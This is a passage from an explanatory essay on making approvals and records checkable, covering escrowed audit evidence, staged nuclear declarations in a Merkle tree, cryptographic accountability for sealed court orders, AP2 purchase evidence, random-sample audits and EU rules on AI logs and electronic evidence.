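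A company can also stall by disputing the auditor's standing, asking for repeated extensions or sending her more documents than she can review. The best remedy is probably a deadline after which the other key holders open the record, because the company then gains very little by delaying. Stone caps the evidence at 20 files and 10 megabytes, which prevents flooding but could exclude a recording of Ana's screen. Each side may appeal once, within 48 hours for large transactions, and four of five new arbitrators must agree on the result.

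If the arbitrators miss their deadline, the buyer gets a refund. This stops money from being stuck indefinitely, but it gives a buyer with a weak case a reason to hope for delay. An audit agreement should instead require a ruling against whichever side caused the delay.

### A nuclear declaration opened in steps

States face a harder version of the same problem in arms control. In talks with North Korea, the United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites early on. North Korea had reason to fear that the list would become a target map if the talks failed. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) proposes that North Korea seal the whole list first and then open it site by site.

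Their design divides the map into a grid of one-minute steps in latitude and longitude, which gives 420 × 360 = 151,200 points. Every point has a fixed place in a Merkle tree, 18 steps from the root. The commitment for each point covers either the details of a site or a statement that there is none. Only about 100 to 200 points would contain a site, and outsiders couldn't tell which. North Korea's diplomats could bring the root to the talks on a piece of paper.

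Each site's record has two layers. The outer layer contains the type of facility, its coordinates and status, and a hash of the inner layer. It also includes a random number from the inspectors, which proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving that number. The inner layer lists the warheads, missiles, uranium and plutonium, and can stay sealed until shortly before an inspection.

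The process would then work like this:

1. North Korea publishes the root and agrees not to move weapons between sites.
2. It opens the record of one site, and inspectors compare the record with what they find there.
3. The two sides repeat this as the talks progress. Each match gives the United States more confidence in the records that are still sealed, especially if inspectors choose the sites at random.
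4. If the United States suspects that a site is missing from the list, it names the coordinates, and North Korea opens that place in the tree. If the site is there, inspectors visit it later. If the place is empty, they carry out a special inspection.

In an ordinary sealed list, an inclusion proof can show that a record is present but not that it is absent. With fixed places, North Korea can prove either, and it can't claim to have trouble finding the entry. Ana's company could do the same by giving each of the bank's payment numbers a fixed place. The auditor would name a number, and the company would have to open that place and show either an approval or the word "none". The company could still refuse, but it would find it hard to blame a clerical problem.

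Step 4 works only if the United States learns of a suspicious site in some other way, and naming the coordinates reveals what the United States knows. The paper reports no trial of the scheme. Researchers have since extended the idea. UNIDIR (2025), the UN's disarmament research institute, suggests that a state without a treaty partner could limit its deployed missiles and periodically show that some silos are empty. Public random numbers would select the silos, and satellites would check them. Perry and Zhukov (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, propose a "passport" for each warhead, with zero-knowledge proofs that a state is within its treaty limits.

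### Secret court orders that the public can check

American courts often seal their orders requiring technology companies to hand over users' data, and forbid the companies to tell the users. In 2016 Google received 27,850 requests from US law enforcement, covering 57,392 accounts. Judges often forget to unseal orders when the secrecy period ends. Prosecutors have accused a colleague in Brooklyn of forging judges' signatures for about a year to spy on a love interest.

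Frankle, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, designed a system that lets the public check such orders without reading them:

1. The judge posts a commitment to the order on a public append-only ledger, with the date when the seal expires.
2. The law enforcement agency posts a commitment to its request for data, with a zero-knowledge proof that the request matches an order.
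3. The company posts a commitment to the data it handed over, with a proof that it gave only what the order allowed.
4. After the seal expires, anyone can ask the judge to open the order and can check it against the commitment.

If an agency forged an order, no judge's commitment would match its request, so it couldn't produce a valid proof.

The public can also challenge an agency while the order is still sealed by asking for proof that a request followed a particular rule. The agency must either provide the proof or explain its refusal to a judge, who upholds or overturns the refusal and publishes the decision. This is a good model for company records too, because the party with the secrets doesn't get to decide whether its own refusal stands.

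With the prototype, an agency can prove that it knows what is inside its own commitment, that two commitments contain the same value (such as an email address), or that its commitment matches one of up to 1,000 others without revealing which. The first proof, which is the simplest, would also improve escrow, because a company that sent the custodian random bits instead of a real commitment couldn't prove that it knew how to open them. The proof wouldn't stop the company from losing the record later.

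The system also produces statistics that no single court could compile. Each judge splits a figure, such as the number of orders sent to Google, into twelve secret shares, one for each regional appeals court. The twelve courts compute the total together, and each judge's figure stays secret as long as at least one court's server is secure. They can also count how many judges exceeded a threshold, though this takes much longer.

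| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of a proof | 287 bytes, plus the commitments it refers to |
| Creating a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes |
| Checking either of the simpler proofs | A few milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 100 orders | 40 milliseconds |
| Checking a match with one of 1,000 orders | 338 milliseconds |
| Adding up figures from 300 judges who compute directly with each other | Nearly 8 minutes |
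| Adding up figures from 1,000 judges through the twelve courts | Under 20 seconds |

These speeds are easily good enough for a process in which orders take hours or days. But Frankle and colleagues simulated all the courts on one computer with random data, and the time for the twelve courts excludes sending the shares. Creating proofs also requires key files that total about one gigabyte at the largest sizes. The proof method, like Groth16, needs a secret setup. The researchers suggest that several institutions carry it out together, so that forgery would require all of them to be dishonest.

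An agency and a company that collude can avoid the system by posting nothing to the ledger. Frankle and colleagues leave this to the courts, where a judge should check the ledger before accepting the data as evidence. They also assume that judges log their orders and report their figures honestly. A financial regulator could use the same method to count unapproved payments across 300 companies without learning any company's figure, but a dishonest company could enter zero.

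### The evidence in a disputed AP2 purchase

AP2 tells an investigator how to check the evidence from a disputed purchase. There are four documents: the mandate for the goods, the mandate for the payment, and a receipt for each. The investigator must:

1. Check the checkout mandate by the merchant's rules, including the user's limits on the goods.
2. Recompute the hash of the order from the merchant's signed copy.
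3. Confirm that the checkout receipt refers to the hash of that checkout mandate.
4. Check the payment mandate by the payment processor's rules, using the order hash from the checkout mandate.
5. Confirm that the payment receipt refers to the hash of that payment mandate.

The fourth check seems to omit the user's spending limits. The payment processor's rules require a payment credential that fits the order but don't include those limits, which appear in the credential provider's rules. An investigator should apply the credential provider's rules as well, because someone who followed the list literally could miss a payment above Ana's maximum.

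Getting the documents may be harder than checking them. Suppose Bitwerk sent Ana six tablets instead of laptops. According to AP2, the checkout mandate and its receipt may be available from the shopping agent or the merchant. If the agent's supplier has deleted its copy and Bitwerk refuses to release its own, the credential provider still has a hash that commits to the order, but nobody can prove from that alone what the order contained.

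The specification doesn't cover how long anyone must keep these documents, how to obtain them or how to decide the dispute. It suggests that a later version could let parties request a checkout mandate automatically, using the transaction number in the payment mandate. For now, Ana's company should have the agent send it the four documents right after each purchase.

### Checking a random sample

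A challenge about one payment requires somebody to suspect it first. Random checks can find problems that nobody has noticed. Suppose the company made 1,000 large payments in a year, 20 of them without approval, and the auditor picks 50 at random. The probability that she misses all 20 is

(950/1000) × (949/999) × … × (931/981) ≈ 0.355

Each factor is the chance that one more unapproved payment falls outside her sample. She therefore has about a 64.5% chance of finding at least one. With 100 checks the chance rises to 88%, and she would need about 138 checks to reach 95%.

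The calculation holds only if she picks from payments that are known to have happened, so she should pick from the bank's list rather than the company's log. If the company left the 20 unapproved payments out of its log and she picked from the 980 that remain, she would find none of them however many she checked.

The company must not know in advance which payments the challenger will check, or it could prepare approvals for only those. It should therefore seal all its records before a public random number selects the sample, as in Karamuk and colleagues' audits, and any record it can't open should count as unapproved.

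An auditor who checks 50 of the 1,000 payments at random can find an approval for each one and still miss unapproved payments. If 57 of the 1,000 lacked approval, the 50 checks would miss them all about 5% of the time. If only one lacked approval, the checks would have a 5% chance of finding it. Random checks are good at exposing a company that routinely skips approvals, but to be sure of finding a single unapproved payment, the auditor has to match every payment on the bank's list with an approval.

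### What the law lets a challenger demand

The auditor has a contract with the company, but a challenger without one needs a legal right to see the evidence. The EU AI Act creates several relevant rights and duties, but mainly for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit scoring. An agent that pays a company's own suppliers probably isn't high-risk.

| Subject | What the Act requires | What it leaves out |
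|---|---|---|
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system records events automatically, and the companies that supply and use it keep the logs they control for at least six months | Signatures, or a copy outside the company |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | People can understand, override and stop the system | A person's approval of each action |
| Remote biometric identification (Articles 12 and 14) | At least two competent people separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and the log identifies them | Their signatures |
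| Authorities' access (Article 21) | The supplier gives authorities its documentation and logs on a reasoned request | Access for auditors, insurers or the public |
| Explanations (Article 86) | People significantly affected by a decision can ask what role the AI played and what the main reasons were | A right to see the record |

The rule on biometric matches comes closest to the subject of Ana's dispute, because it requires two named people to confirm a specific result. But the company's own software could write both names into the log. EU or national law may also exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from the two-person rule where applying it would be deemed disproportionate.

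The six-month minimum is short for an audit. If it applied to Ana's payment, the company could lawfully delete the 10 March log on 10 September, three days after the auditor's first request, unless another law or the January agreement prevented it.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Systems already on the market by then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. Existing systems meant for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The right to an explanation also covers only high-risk systems,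 so it will probably have little effect before the main rules apply.

Ana has a separate right under the General Data Protection Regulation to a copy of the personal data the company holds about her, which should include much of her approval record. The European Commission has proposed changes to that regulation too, but they are still under negotiation, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

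#### Courts and electronic evidence

Courts have stronger powers than most challengers. In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents in proportion to what is at stake, and a judge can restrict who sees trade secrets. If a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic evidence and it can't be replaced, the court can order measures to repair the harm. If the party destroyed the evidence to keep it from the other side, the court can presume it was unfavourable or even decide the case against that party. German courts can order a party to produce a document and, if it refuses, may accept the opponent's account of what the document says.

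The EU's Product Liability Directive, which covers software and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, has a similar rule. If an injured person presents a plausible claim, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The directive covers harm to people, their property and their data, so it wouldn't help Ana's company recover its money.

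The eIDAS regulation governs how much weight electronic evidence carries in the EU. A court may not reject an electronic signature solely because it is electronic or falls short of the qualified standard, so Ana's YubiKey signature is admissible. The regulation also gives some outside records a legal presumption in their favour:

- A qualified time-stamp is presumed to show the correct time and unchanged data.
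- Records in a qualified electronic ledger are presumed to be intact and in the right order.
- Documents in a qualified electronic archive are presumed to be intact and to come from their stated source.

If the company's custodian is a qualified provider, anyone who claims the custodian altered Ana's record has to produce evidence. The presumptions don't cover whether the record was true when the company deposited it.

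None of these laws requires a company to prove cryptographically that a person approved an AI system's action. The closest requirement is the EU's dynamic-linking rule for electronic payments, but it applies to banks and doesn't require a code that outsiders can check.
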